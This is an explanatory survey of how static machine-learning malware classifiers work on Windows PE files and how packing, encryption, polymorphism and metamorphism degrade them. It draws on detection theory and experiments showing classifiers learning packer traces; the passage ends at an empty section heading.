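# How static machine-learning malware classifiers hold up against packing, polymorphism and metamorphism

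## How static classifiers read a program, and how malware changes its code

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products traditionally recognise it by signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malicious files. A signature rarely matches files its author has not examined, and there are many files to examine. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024. Researchers and antivirus companies therefore turned to machine learning. A malware classifier is a statistical model that learns from a large set of files labelled malicious or benign, then labels files outside that set.

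The evidence for the label can come from static analysis, which examines the program file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program in a controlled environment and records what it does. Behaviour is the more direct evidence, but collecting it takes time and computing power. Malware can also detect that it is running inside a virtual machine, the simulated computer that analysts use for containment, and act differently there. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, report that many researchers consider an undetectable virtual machine effectively impossible. Static analysis avoids both problems and is fast enough to check a file before the user opens it.

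The weakness of static classification is that programs with different bytes and instructions can behave the same way. Malware authors exploit this through obfuscation, which is any change that makes code harder to analyse without changing what it does. How accurate a classifier remains depends on which parts of the file it uses and which parts the obfuscation alters.

### The parts of a Windows program file

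Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file opens with a short header left over from the DOS operating system, and the last field of that header points to the PE header. The PE header holds the values that Windows needs to load the program, such as the type of processor, the number of sections and the address where execution starts. It also gives the position and size of several tables. The import table matters most to malware analysts because it lists the functions that the program imports from Windows and other libraries, which helps them infer what the program can do.

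The sections follow the headers. Compilers usually put machine code in a section named .text. Microsoft describes .data as the default place for global variables and .rdata as the place for read-only data such as text strings, while .rsrc holds resources such as icons. Some files also have an overlay, which is data stored after the last section. Many files contain a Rich Header, an undocumented field that records which tools built the program, and some carry a publisher's digital signature.

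Only the DOS header has a fixed position. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that almost everything else in the file can move, and functions can change places within the code, without affecting behaviour as long as the addresses stay consistent.

Many classifiers use header fields as features, which are the measured properties a model receives as input. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, converts each file into 2,568 numbers. These cover the headers, sections, Rich Header and signature, along with byte statistics and 76 strings or string patterns. Another 88 features record errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malicious files often fail to parse correctly, especially after packing.

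### Byte features

A static classifier can use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes or opcodes, as features. Raff and Nicholas give the example of the four bytes DE AD BE EF, which contain three 2-grams: DEAD, ADBE and BEEF. A file of L bytes contains L − n + 1 overlapping byte n-grams, so a 300,000-byte program has 299,995 6-grams, many of them repeats. For each n-gram on a fixed list from its training, the classifier records a 1 if the n-gram occurs in the file and a 0 if it does not. The resulting vector x has the same length for every file.

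In a linear model, training gives every listed n-gram a weight, positive if it indicates malware and negative if it indicates benign software. The label is the sign of the weighted sum w·x. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the label, can take the same vector x as input.

The choice of n is a compromise. There are 256ⁿ possible n-grams, about 280 trillion for n = 6, so counting long ones takes a lot of computing resources, while short ones carry little meaning. An instruction for the x86 processors in most Windows computers can be up to 15 bytes long, and Raff and Nicholas note that a run of six bytes is too short to cover a whole instruction 2.4% of the time. N-grams also have to match exactly, and changing one byte in the middle of a file alters all six 6-grams that contain it.

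A raw-byte network avoids the list altogether. It is a neural network that takes the file's bytes as input, with no hand-built features. The best-known example is MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017 for files of up to about two million bytes. The 300,000-byte program passes through it as follows:

1. The network replaces each byte with a short vector of numbers, which it adjusts during training. Byte values are codes and have no natural order of size, so using them directly as quantities would mislead the model.
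2. It applies 128 filters to the sequence in windows of 500 bytes, moving 500 bytes at a time. That makes 600 windows. Each filter produces a high number where the bytes fit a pattern from training.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the highest number from anywhere in the file. This step, max-pooling, reduces the program to 128 numbers and discards the positions of the patterns.
4. A final set of layers turns the 128 numbers into a score for maliciousness.

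Max-pooling suits program files because their contents can move around. It also suits the common case in which someone has added a little malicious code to a large benign program, since averaging over the whole file would dilute the signal from the few informative windows.

In the 2017 tests, Raff and colleagues trained MalConv and a byte n-gram model on about two million files from an antivirus company, then tested both models on other files from that company and on a separate public collection. On the public collection, MalConv reached 94.0% balanced accuracy, which gives malicious and benign files equal weight, against 82.6% for the n-gram model. On the company's files, the n-gram model was slightly ahead, at 91.6% to 90.9%. These results show that the n-gram model depended more on peculiarities of its training source. Raff and colleagues then traced which windows had driven MalConv's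 output for 224 files. Between 58% and 61% of those windows were in the PE header, where earlier n-gram models had got almost all of their information. MalConv used some code, but it relied mostly on the header even though it took the whole file as input.

Newer networks have improved on these figures. In 2026, Eljamal and Hendawi retrained MalConv and compared it with MalwareFormer, their own raw-byte network, which uses the transformer design used in language models. Given only the first 50,000 bytes of each file, MalConv reached 95.71% accuracy and MalwareFormer 98.35%. The test files came from the same public dataset as the training files, so the experiment does not measure how well either network classifies files packed with an unfamiliar packer.

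### Opcode features

An opcode classifier starts with a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions. Each instruction has an opcode, such as MOV or CALL, that names the operation. Most also have operands, which are the constants, memory addresses or registers (small storage slots inside the processor) that the operation works on. Many classifiers drop the operands because, as Raff and Nicholas explain, when the core of a malicious program moves to a new place in the file, its addresses change but its opcodes don't. Dropping operands loses detail, so some researchers keep each operand's type and discard only its value. Others also distinguish between machine encodings that share a name. CMP, the comparison instruction, has nine such encodings, and separating encodings in this way made opcode n-grams more accurate in a 2017 experiment that Raff and Nicholas describe.

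For the example program, the disassembler might produce the sequence PUSH, MOV, SUB, CALL, which contains three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. The classifier counts every n-gram and usually weights the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). An n-gram's weight in a file is its frequency there multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of training files and d is the number that contain the n-gram. A pair of opcodes that occurs in every program gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0. A pair that occurs in one program out of a thousand has its frequency multiplied by about 6.9. These features capture order only over a few instructions, and some researchers instead score the whole opcode sequence with a hidden Markov model.

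Features based on a program's instructions depend on correct disassembly. x86 instructions vary in length, so a disassembler that starts one byte too late can produce a plausible list of the wrong instructions. Outright failure is rarer. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020), a study of packed Windows programs, reports that disassembly failed for 2,200 of 341,444 packed files. But a disassembler can succeed on a packed file and still recover none of the original program's instructions, because they are no longer there in readable form.

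### Choosing which features to keep

The number of distinct n-grams is far too large for most classifiers, so researchers select a small share of them before training. A common criterion is information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

IG = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the label, X records whether the file contains the feature, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the training files are malicious, H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose an n-gram occurs in 40% of the malicious files and 10% of the benign ones. Among the files that contain it, 80% are malicious, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Among the others, 40% are malicious, which leaves 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.91 bits, so the n-gram's information gain is 0.09 bits. An n-gram equally common in both classes has an information gain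 of zero.

To select n-gram features, Aghakhani and colleagues drew 1,000 files at random and found 1,060,957,223 distinct byte 6-grams. Only 204,502 of these, about one in 5,000, occurred in more than 1% of the files. They ranked those by information gain and kept the top 13,000, where the gain had roughly levelled off. There were far fewer distinct opcode n-grams, 5,373,170 with lengths of up to four. Of these, 51,942 occurred in more than 0.1% of the packed files, and the researchers kept the best 2,500.

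The frequency cut makes the computation possible, and a pattern that almost never recurs would be of little use on new files. The cut also excludes any byte pattern found in only one malware family if that family supplies ten or fewer of the 1,000 sampled files.

More seriously, information gain gives a high score to features strongly associated with the label, whatever the cause. If the malicious training files share a packer that the benign files lack, bytes from the packer's own code will rank near the top. Researchers can also use the same procedure as a defence, by removing features that an attacker can easily change.

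### Packing, encryption, polymorphism and metamorphism

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the program when it runs. Packing the example program turns its code and data into a block of bytes that look random. The starting address now points to the unpacking routine, and a much shorter import table often replaces the original. When the user starts the program, the routine rebuilds the original code in memory and jumps to it, so the program behaves as before. The packed file must still have valid headers, and depending on the packer it may keep its resources and its Rich Header. Many packers insert nearly the same unpacking routine into every file. Legitimate developers also use packers, to shrink their programs or to hinder copying, so a packed file is not necessarily malicious.

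Encryption can hide more of a program than compression does. Compression uses no key, so the same tool with the same settings turns identical input into identical output, and traces of the input can remain. When each copy of a program is encrypted with a strong cipher and a new key, two encrypted copies share no more bytes than they would by chance. Both methods usually raise the entropy of the bytes they transform. Byte entropy ranges from 0 to 8 bits and reaches 8 when all 256 values are equally frequent. Eljamal and Hendawi found that benign files cluster between about 5.8 and 6.3. However, the entropy of a whole file is an unreliable test for packing, and Raff and Nicholas cite Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that many packers lower it.

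Malware that encrypts its body must leave at least the first instructions of its decryption routine unencrypted, because the processor has to execute them. If the routine is the same in every copy, an ordinary signature can match it. Polymorphic malware also has an encrypted body, but its decryption routine differs from copy to copy. The body itself does not change, so a scanner that checks memory after the program has decrypted itself finds the same code every time.

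Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body from copy to copy without needing encryption, so there is no constant body to find, even in memory. But a disassembler can still read the code, and its entropy can remain that of an ordinary program. The rewriting can also leave the import table, strings and resources unchanged. An author can combine all of these techniques in a single file.

In *SoK* (2015), Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues sorted packers into six types, graded by how hard it is to recover the original code from a running program. In Type I, a single routine restores the whole program. Type II runs several routines in sequence, each unpacking the next, and Type III adds loops among them. Type IV mixes some of the packer's protective code into the running program, although the complete original is still in memory at some point. Type V unpacks the original piece by piece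 as execution reaches it, and Type VI also repacks each piece after use, so that only one fragment is visible at a time. Type III was the most common, accounting for 51.4% of 685 samples from off-the-shelf packers and 65.6% of 6,088 malware files from 2007 to 2014 that used custom packers. Types V and VI together made up under 3% of either group. A static classifier never runs the program, so a Type I packer with strong encryption can hide as much from it as a Type VI packer does.

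### Four ways to rewrite code

Polymorphic malware rewrites its decryption routine and metamorphic malware rewrites all of its code, but both use the same few operations. Dead-code insertion adds instructions that never affect the program's behaviour. Instruction substitution replaces an instruction, or a short group of them, with an equivalent. Register renaming moves a value to a different processor register and adjusts the instructions that use it. Reordering changes the sequence of instructions that do not depend on one another, or moves whole blocks of code and connects them with jumps.

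| Kind of rewriting | Byte n-grams | Opcode n-grams without operands | Counts of single opcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Break at each insertion | Break at each insertion | Rise for the added opcodes |
| Instruction substitution | Change around each replacement | Change wherever the opcode differs | Shift from old opcodes to new ones |
| Register renaming | Change wherever the code names the register | Stay the same | Stay the same |
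| Reordering | Break at the edges of moved pieces | Break at the edges of moved pieces | Stay the same, apart from added jumps |

Dead code disrupts long n-grams more than short ones. One extra instruction in the middle of a sequence breaks the three opcode 4-grams that spanned that point and creates four new ones, but it breaks only one 2-gram. Dropping operands makes a classifier less sensitive to register renaming, but distinguishing the nine encodings of CMP removes part of that benefit, because some encodings are specific to one register. Byte n-grams also change when code grows or moves, because the distances stored in jumps and calls elsewhere in the program change, even in code the malware author didn't edit.

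Researchers have tried features that tolerate some of these changes. Raff and Nicholas describe n-perms, which ignore the order of opcodes within an n-gram, so ACB and BCA count as the same feature. N-perms tolerate small reorderings and make longer sequences practical to use, but they also merge sequences that do different things. There is no comparable rule for which changes a raw-byte network tolerates, because the effect of a change depends on the patterns its filters have learned.

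### Measuring errors

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it labels malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious files that it labels benign. The detection rate, or recall, is 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Overall accuracy is the share of all files with the correct label, and it depends on the mix of files as well as on the classifier:

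accuracy = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)

where p is the malicious share, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. When p is small, the first term almost vanishes, and missed malware hardly affects the result.

If a company scans 100,000 files and 100 are malicious, a classifier that labels every file benign is 99.9% accurate but catches no malware. Eljamal and Hendawi measured a false positive rate of 1.94% and a false negative rate of 1.42% for MalwareFormer. At those rates, a classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 malicious files but raise about 1,940 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. Its accuracy would be 98.1%, lower than that of the classifier that catches nothing. In the test set, which was 57% malware, the same rates meant that nearly 99% of alarms were correct.

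Accuracy can also hide errors on benign files when most of the test files are malware. Eljamal and Hendawi grouped their test files by the entropy of the bytes that the network received. In the highest group, 7 to 8 bits, MalwareFormer was 99.06% accurate, its best result for any group, but its false positive rate was 14.24%. The published rates imply that only about 300 of the group's 5,011 files were benign, so mislabelling one in seven of them lowered the group's accuracy only slightly.

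Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on malicious files and its accuracy on benign files, so the ratio of the two in the test set does not affect it. AUC (area under the curve), another common measure, is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one. It is useful for ranking files for human analysts, but it does not measure performance at the threshold where a product raises the alarm. In the 2026 comparison, the older network AvastNet had a slightly higher AUC than MalwareFormer (99.68% against 99.61%) but produced more false positives and more false negatives at the threshold used.

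Antivirus products need very low false positive rates, because users who keep losing legitimate programs switch the product off. Raff and Nicholas found in 2020 that studies focused on this problem typically achieved rates between 0.1% and 1%, while a 2016 test of commercial products produced fewer than 20 false positives in over a million files. Even a 0.1% rate would give the company in the example about as many false alarms as real detections. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate in advance and report the detection rate at that level. Saxe and Berlin did so in 2015 with a limit of 0.1%, and their detection rate fell from 95.2% to 67.7% when they tested on programs with later build dates than the training files.

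## What theory says about detecting encrypted and rewritten code

No program can sort every possible program correctly into viruses and harmless software. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses in the narrow sense, meaning programs that infect other programs by inserting copies of themselves, possibly altered ones. Much of the theory of malware detection concerns viruses, because copying is easier to define exactly than harm. Cohen's argument runs as follows:

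1. Suppose a detector D can examine any program, always finishes and is always right.
2. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself. P exits if D labels it a virus, and infects other programs if D labels it harmless.
3. If D labels P a virus, P never infects anything, so the label is wrong. If D labels P harmless, P spreads, so the label is wrong again.
4. This contradicts the first step, so D cannot exist.

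Alan Turing had used the same kind of self-reference in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect virus detector would solve this problem, known as the halting problem. For any harmless program Q, someone could build a new program that runs Q and then infects other files, and this new program would be a virus if and only if Q stops.

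Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always determine whether two rewritten versions of a program are equivalent. Cohen also concluded that precise detection by behaviour is impossible, so dynamic analysis doesn't solve the problem.

*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus that no program can detect without error, an exception to Cohen's view that a suitable detector exists for any particular virus. Chess and White define a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A detector for that virus must finish on every program and flag only the members of the set. In their example, part of each copy can be any program. For any proposed detector, one candidate copy therefore contains the detector itself and spreads only if the detector fails to flag it, so the detector is wrong whether or not it flags that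 program. Even a complete analysis of a captured copy would not make an error-free detector possible. The proof still holds if the detector may confuse this virus with others, as long as it never flags an uninfected program.

Chess and White expected their proof to have little immediate practical effect. The false positives in the proof are programs that closely resemble the virus but exit before spreading, and no user would object to an alarm about one.

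### Detection with limited time and memory

These proofs assume a computer with unlimited time and memory. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption and studies whether a program will ever unpack itself, defined as executing data as code or overwriting its own instructions. On an unlimited machine, no procedure can always answer this. With limited memory, a program has a finite number of possible states, so a detector can run it until it stops or must be repeating itself. This always finishes, but on a real computer it could take far longer than the lifetime of the universe. With a limit on the number of steps the program may run, the problem is NP-complete.

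A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and a quick method for solving it on every input would lead to quick methods for all other problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

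Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete*, proved this result for a known virus of limited length in a known computing environment. The proof turns a logical formula with N variables into a virus whose successive copies test the 2ᴺ possible assignments of true and false to those variables. Each copy carries a counter and a record of whether any assignment has worked so far. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the third of the four assignments works, with x₀ false and x₁ true, so the copy produced after all four tests carries the record "true". If a formula has no solution, no descendant ever carries that record. A detector that could always tell quickly whether a file is a genuine descendant of the virus could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any such formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem.

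Borello and Mé (2008), in *Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses*, extended the result to one class of metamorphic viruses. A virus in this class divides its code into blocks, shuffles them and connects them with conditional jumps, each with two possible destinations. To detect it, a program must determine whether a suspect file is a rearrangement of the original virus that still runs the blocks in their original order. Borello and Mé proved that this problem is NP-complete if every path through the suspect program can be executed, an assumption that static analysis often makes but that isn't always true. They noted that existing metamorphic viruses could not use the method directly, because such a virus has to recover its own structure before it can produce the next copy.

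Finding the exact value of even a single number in a program, such as the destination of a jump, can be hard for a static analyser. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that code can be rewritten so that the number depends on a satisfiability problem, while the running program always computes the right value. A static analyser that finds such numbers exactly in every case must therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

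In 2007, Moser and colleagues also tested rewritten copies of three worms. Two of four commercial scanners missed all three copies, and the other two missed one each. A research tool that searched the code for self-copying behaviour missed all three, partly because the disassembler no longer produced usable output. The scanners that still worked relied at least partly on bytes in the data section, which the rewriting had not changed. The hardness proof does not cover such evidence. It also does not cover signs of the rewriting itself, which Moser and colleagues suggest a detector could flag, though this would also cause false alarms on legitimate protected software. They concluded that static detection needs dynamic analysis alongside it.

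### Detectors that are allowed to make mistakes

All of these theorems concern detectors that must be right in every case. A statistical classifier only needs low error rates on the files it meets. Cohen's theorem has the form

for every detector D, there is a program P that D labels wrongly,

whereas the false negative rate is an average over malicious files. If D misses one malicious file in a million, the theorem is satisfied and the false negative rate is 0.0001%. Filiol and Josse (2007), in *A statistical model for undecidable viral detection*, dealt with statistical tests directly. As Bueno and colleagues summarise the result, the probability of a false positive can never reach zero. Any rate above zero remains possible, including the very low ones that antivirus products need.

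NP-completeness is also about a problem's hardest inputs. Bueno and colleagues point to hardware verification, where engineers check that a circuit can never enter a forbidden state. This problem is NP-complete too, yet the designs that software could check grew from about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s to about 5,000 by 2013.

Spinellis described a "good-enough" detector for the virus used in the 2003 proof. It flags any file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the counter and the record contain. It runs in time proportional to the file's length, and its only false positives are near-copies that the virus could never have produced. Borello and Mé likewise conceded that their theorem seems far from real detection, where some false positives are acceptable.

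This defence has a weakness, because an average depends on the mix of files and malware authors can change that mix. Cohen observed that for any particular detection scheme, some virus can get past it. An attacker who knows the classifier can look for files it mislabels, although some classifiers come with a proof that changing a file within a stated limit cannot change its label.

Venkatachalam and Stamp, in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, put the 2008 theorem to a practical test. They built a virus generator that meets Borello and Mé's conditions and produced 200 variants of one virus. Scanners from McAfee and Avast detected the original but none of the variants. Venkatachalam and Stamp then trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, on opcodes from the variants. The model scores a file by

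(1/T) log P(o₁, …, o_T | model),

where o₁ to o_T are the file's opcodes. This measures how well the sequence fits the virus family, and dividing by T makes long and short files comparable. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the model on 160 variants and scored the other 40 alongside 40 normal programs. In these experiments, from about 2010, a threshold always existed that separated the two groups without error. It still worked when they added 40 unrelated viruses, although some of those scored well above the normal programs.

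This result is consistent with the theorem, because the model doesn't determine whether a file is a rearrangement of the original virus and would give a high score to any program with similar opcode patterns. The experiment does show that static detection can catch viruses of this class in practice. Shuffling blocks leaves the order of opcodes within each block intact, which can be enough for a statistical model to detect the virus even when the original block order is hard to reconstruct.

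The experiment is less convincing as an estimate of error rates. All the variants came from one generator and one original virus, and the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the scores. There were no false positives, but with only 40 normal programs tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Venkatachalam and Stamp report that a later generator, by Lin and Stamp, evaded both signature scanners and this type of model.

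### What strong encryption removes

The hardness proofs cover cases where the file contains evidence about the program, but extracting it may take too long. Strong encryption is a different problem for a classifier because the encrypted bytes alone contain no usable evidence.

Let m be the original program, k a random key used for only one copy, and c the encrypted result. With a perfect cipher, the probability of each possible c is the same for every m of a given length. The simplest example is the one-time pad, which combines each byte of the program with its own random key byte. Each encrypted byte is then equally likely to take any of the 256 values, whatever the original byte was. It follows that

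H(Y | c, length) = H(Y | length),

where Y is again the label and H is entropy. Once the classifier knows the length, the encrypted bytes reduce its uncertainty about the label by zero bits. The same is true of anything it computes from them, whether n-gram counts or the filters of a raw-byte network. More training data would not help.

Practical ciphers such as AES, a widely used encryption standard, use a short key and don't meet this condition exactly. But no known practical method can distinguish properly encrypted AES output from random bytes without the key. In 300,000 random bytes, the chance of finding any particular 6-gram is about one in a billion, so a 6-gram from the encrypted part of a training file will almost never turn up in a new file.

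A program that decrypts itself usually carries its key, so the file still contains the information needed to recover the original program. To use that information, a classifier would have to find the key and decrypt the code, which is very different from recognising recurring patterns. Antivirus products can instead run the program in an emulator, a simulated computer, until it decrypts itself, but that is dynamic analysis.

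A static classifier is left with three sources of evidence:

- **Size.** Encryption by itself barely changes the length of a program, so the encrypted part can reveal roughly how long the original was. Compression or padding makes this less exact.
- **Entropy.** Encrypted contents have high entropy whether they are malicious or benign, so this helps only if malware authors and legitimate developers use encryption at different rates.
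- **Unencrypted parts.** These include the headers, the decryption routine and anything else that the packer leaves readable.

If the unencrypted parts are also the same for both classes, a classifier has almost nothing to learn from. Aghakhani and colleagues found that their classifier could not separate malicious from benign programs that they had fully encrypted in this way. Chaumette, Ly and Tabary note in *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation* that detecting polymorphic viruses often means recognising the decryption routine.

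### Whether a model can learn the decryption routine

*On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009) makes the strongest case for pessimism about learning. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. If the shellcode is encrypted, its decryption routine is typically only 30 to 50 bytes long. Song and colleagues ran an automated search for 10-byte sequences that modify nearby memory as such routines do. After several weeks it had found about two million, with no sign of slowing down. Apart from two byte values, the average byte frequencies were close to those of random noise, and the three-byte sequences (3-grams) within them were spread throughout the space of possible 3-grams. The researchers concluded that modelling self-modifying shellcode with signatures and certain kinds of statistical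 model is "likely an intractable problem", and suggested modelling normal content instead.

This evidence comes from a search, not a proof, and data with flat byte statistics can still contain a recognisable pattern. For example, in 10-byte strings whose first nine bytes are random and whose tenth repeats the first, every byte value and every 3-gram is equally common. Yet a one-line check for whether the first and tenth bytes match can distinguish nearly all such strings from random ones. The study's result counts most heavily against models that rely on byte frequencies or short n-grams. The study also examined fragments of network traffic, whereas a classifier for Windows programs can use headers and other parts of the file.

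Malware authors' tools generate only some of the decryption routines that could exist. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the sequences their search found were less constrained than the output of the real tools they had examined. Chaumette and colleagues go further and argue that most mutation engines, the parts of viruses that generate new decryption routines, follow fairly simple grammars. They propose extracting the grammar from the engine's own code. If the analysis covers everything the engine can produce, the resulting signature matches every copy, including forms no analyst has seen. The method requires a captured sample of the engine, and it works poorly on metamorphic viruses, whose engines take the previous copy's code as input.

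## Experiments with packed programs: training data and unfamiliar packers

Packers differ in how much evidence they leave in a file, and a classifier's ability to use that evidence depends on its training data. Few researchers had tested either effect before 2020. Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static malware classifiers and found that ten did not mention packing or obfuscation, while another ten used only unpacked programs. Seven claimed good results on both packed and unpacked files but did not discuss whether their benign and malicious files were packed at different rates. The other three focused on packed programs but relied on signature tools such as PEiD, which misses about 30% of packed files.

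If nearly all the packed files in a training set are malicious, a classifier can reach high accuracy just by detecting packing. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) described this risk and included a test for it, in which benign and malicious files were both packed with UPX, a popular free packer.

Such a classifier would fail in practice because legitimate developers use packers too. In one security company's files from 2015 to 2018, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of benign ones. *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (2024) reports shares of about 60% and 52% in BODMAS, a public collection from 2019 and 2020. In the 200,000 files of *ViPER* (2026), the shares are even closer, at 76.20% and 73.08%. Half of those files are malicious, so a rule that called every packed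 file malicious and every unpacked file benign would be right only 51.6% of the time. These shares also depend on the tool used to detect packing. *PackHero* (2025) notes that signature-based tools need new handwritten signatures for each new packer.

### How the 2020 study built its datasets

Aghakhani and colleagues began with 85,984 Windows programs that were circulating in 2017. An antivirus company supplied 29,573 of them, and the rest came from EMBER, the forerunner of the EMBER2024 benchmark. They compared the company's labels, which drew on dynamic analysis, with the majority vote of seven antivirus products and, for the EMBER files, with EMBER's own labels. They discarded 4,113 files on which these sources disagreed. This made the labels more reliable but probably removed some of the hardest files to classify.

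To find out which programs were packed, the researchers ran them in two systems that detect unpacking as it happens and searched them for the signatures of known packers. They counted a file as packed if any of these methods flagged it. That left 5,752 malicious files that seemed not to be packed, but when the researchers examined 20 of them by hand, they found unpacking code in 18, so they dropped the whole group. A similar check of 100 benign programs that seemed not to be packed found no packing.

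The resulting dataset, called the wild dataset, contains 50,724 programs, of which 4,396 are unpacked and benign, 12,647 are packed and benign, and 33,681 are packed and malicious. Signatures identified the packer in only about a fifth of the packed files. Among those, the packers often differed between benign and malicious files. For example, dxpack appeared in 2,293 malicious files and no benign ones, and MPRESS in 955 malicious files and three benign ones.

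To control which packer each file used, the researchers repacked the wild dataset with nine commercial or free packers and their own AES encryption tool, producing the lab dataset of 341,444 files. The section on theory covers the results for the AES tool. After repacking, 94.56% of the files still behaved like the originals.

The lab dataset has two complications. First, every packer failed on some programs. tElock worked on 89% of the malicious programs but only 31% of the benign ones, while MPRESS worked on 34% of the malicious programs and 65% of the benign ones. Differences in error rates between packers can therefore come partly from which programs each could pack. Second, all of the malware and about three-quarters of the benign programs were already packed before the lab packed them. If traces of the first layer of packing survive the second, they could help a classifier separate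 the classes.

The researchers extracted 56,543 features from each file, covering headers, sections, imports, the Rich Header, byte and opcode n-grams, strings, file size and entropy. They trained three kinds of model: a random forest, MalConv and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. The main results are for the random forest, which was the easiest to interpret and the most accurate in most experiments. The researchers report similar findings for the other two. Except in experiments that needed a special design, they trained on 70% of the files and tested on 30%, with equal numbers of benign and malicious files, and averaged the results over five random splits.

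These experiments used only 32-bit x86 Windows programs. The researchers excluded shared libraries, and also .NET programs because one of their packing detectors could not handle them.

### Training data that links packing to malware

In the first experiment, the 2020 random forest trained on 3,956 unpacked benign files and 3,956 packed malicious ones. On new files of the same two kinds, it had a false positive rate of 2.64% and a false negative rate of 3.82%. On the 12,647 packed benign files, its false positive rate was 23.40%, or about 2,960 false alarms. This problem would not have shown up in a test without packed benign files.

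The false positive rate was far higher when benign and malicious files shared the same packers. In another of the 2020 experiments, the packed files came from the lab dataset, spread evenly over the nine packers. The classifier, trained without packed benign files, flagged 99.76% of the packed benign test files. The rate was lower on the wild dataset, probably because many of its packed benign programs used different packers from the malware and so lacked some of the traces that the classifier had learned to treat as malicious.

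A classifier can also learn to tell one packer from another. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a random forest to identify which of nine packers had packed each lab file, and its precision and recall were 99.99% for every packer. They then trained malware classifiers on benign files from four of the packers and malicious files from the other five, and tested them on malicious files from the four and benign files from the five. Across all such splits of the nine packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%.

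Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The classifiers scored far lower because they had learned to classify files by packer, a rule that held for every training file but no test file. A model that used only the packer would have scored 0%, so even in the best case, other evidence outweighed the packer for only about one file in eight.

Gibert and colleagues found the same bias in 2024 with newer files and different tools. They used eight packing and obfuscation tools and five models. The models were MalConv, three networks that treat a file's bytes as pixels in a greyscale image, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and used EMBER's features. In one experiment, the benign training files were packed with UPX, Themida, Enigma or MPRESS, and the malicious ones were processed with the other four tools. LightGBM detected at most 3.5% of malware packed with any of the first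 four tools, and it flagged as malicious over 99% of benign files processed with three of the other four.

In this 2024 test, the researchers also trained the models without any packed files, so that the training data contained no link between packing and malware. The models still misclassified many packed programs. LightGBM's false positive rate was 0.27% on unpacked files, 26.55% on files packed with UPX and 100% on files from one encrypting tool. ResNet, one of the image networks, mostly made the opposite error on files from another tool, missing 87% of the malware but flagging only about 11% of the benign files. Removing packed files from the training set therefore does not prevent these errors, and it is hard to predict whether a model will flag benign packed files or miss packed malware.

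### Adding packed benign files

The obvious remedy is to train on both benign and malicious packed files. Aghakhani and colleagues (2020) tested this with a training set of 3,077 benign and 3,077 malicious files, gradually replacing the unpacked benign files with packed ones. On the lab files, the false positive rate for packed programs fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. With no unpacked files left in training, the classifier had an overall false positive rate of 12.24% and a false negative rate of 11.16%.

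Those error rates are too high for an antivirus product, but much lower than guessing would produce. The benign and malicious files were packed with the same nine packers in equal proportions, so the choice of packer could not explain the result. The packed files must have kept some information that distinguished the classes, though not necessarily about what the programs do.

Replacing unpacked training files with packed ones can increase false positives. When the researchers did this with the wild dataset in 2020, the false positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24%. Adding packed files of only one class reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In 2024, Gibert and colleagues kept the unpacked files and added up to 18,000 packed malicious ones. The models caught more malware but flagged more benign programs. When only packed benign files were added, the models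 flagged fewer benign programs but caught less malware.

Models trained on balanced data can still learn other shortcuts. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used the wild dataset again to train two newer models, TabNet and XGBoost, on six mixes in which the packed share of the benign files ranged from none to all. TabNet's accuracy was above 90% in every mix and XGBoost's above 95%. Mohammed and Zhang then approximated each model with a small decision tree and inspected the tree's main features to see what the model relied on. As the mix changed, the models shifted from compiler traces to digital signature data and text fragments, but code was never their main evidence. The wild dataset does not match packers between malicious and benign files, so the models may have been able to recognise packers even in the fully packed mix.

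### Packers that are missing from the training data

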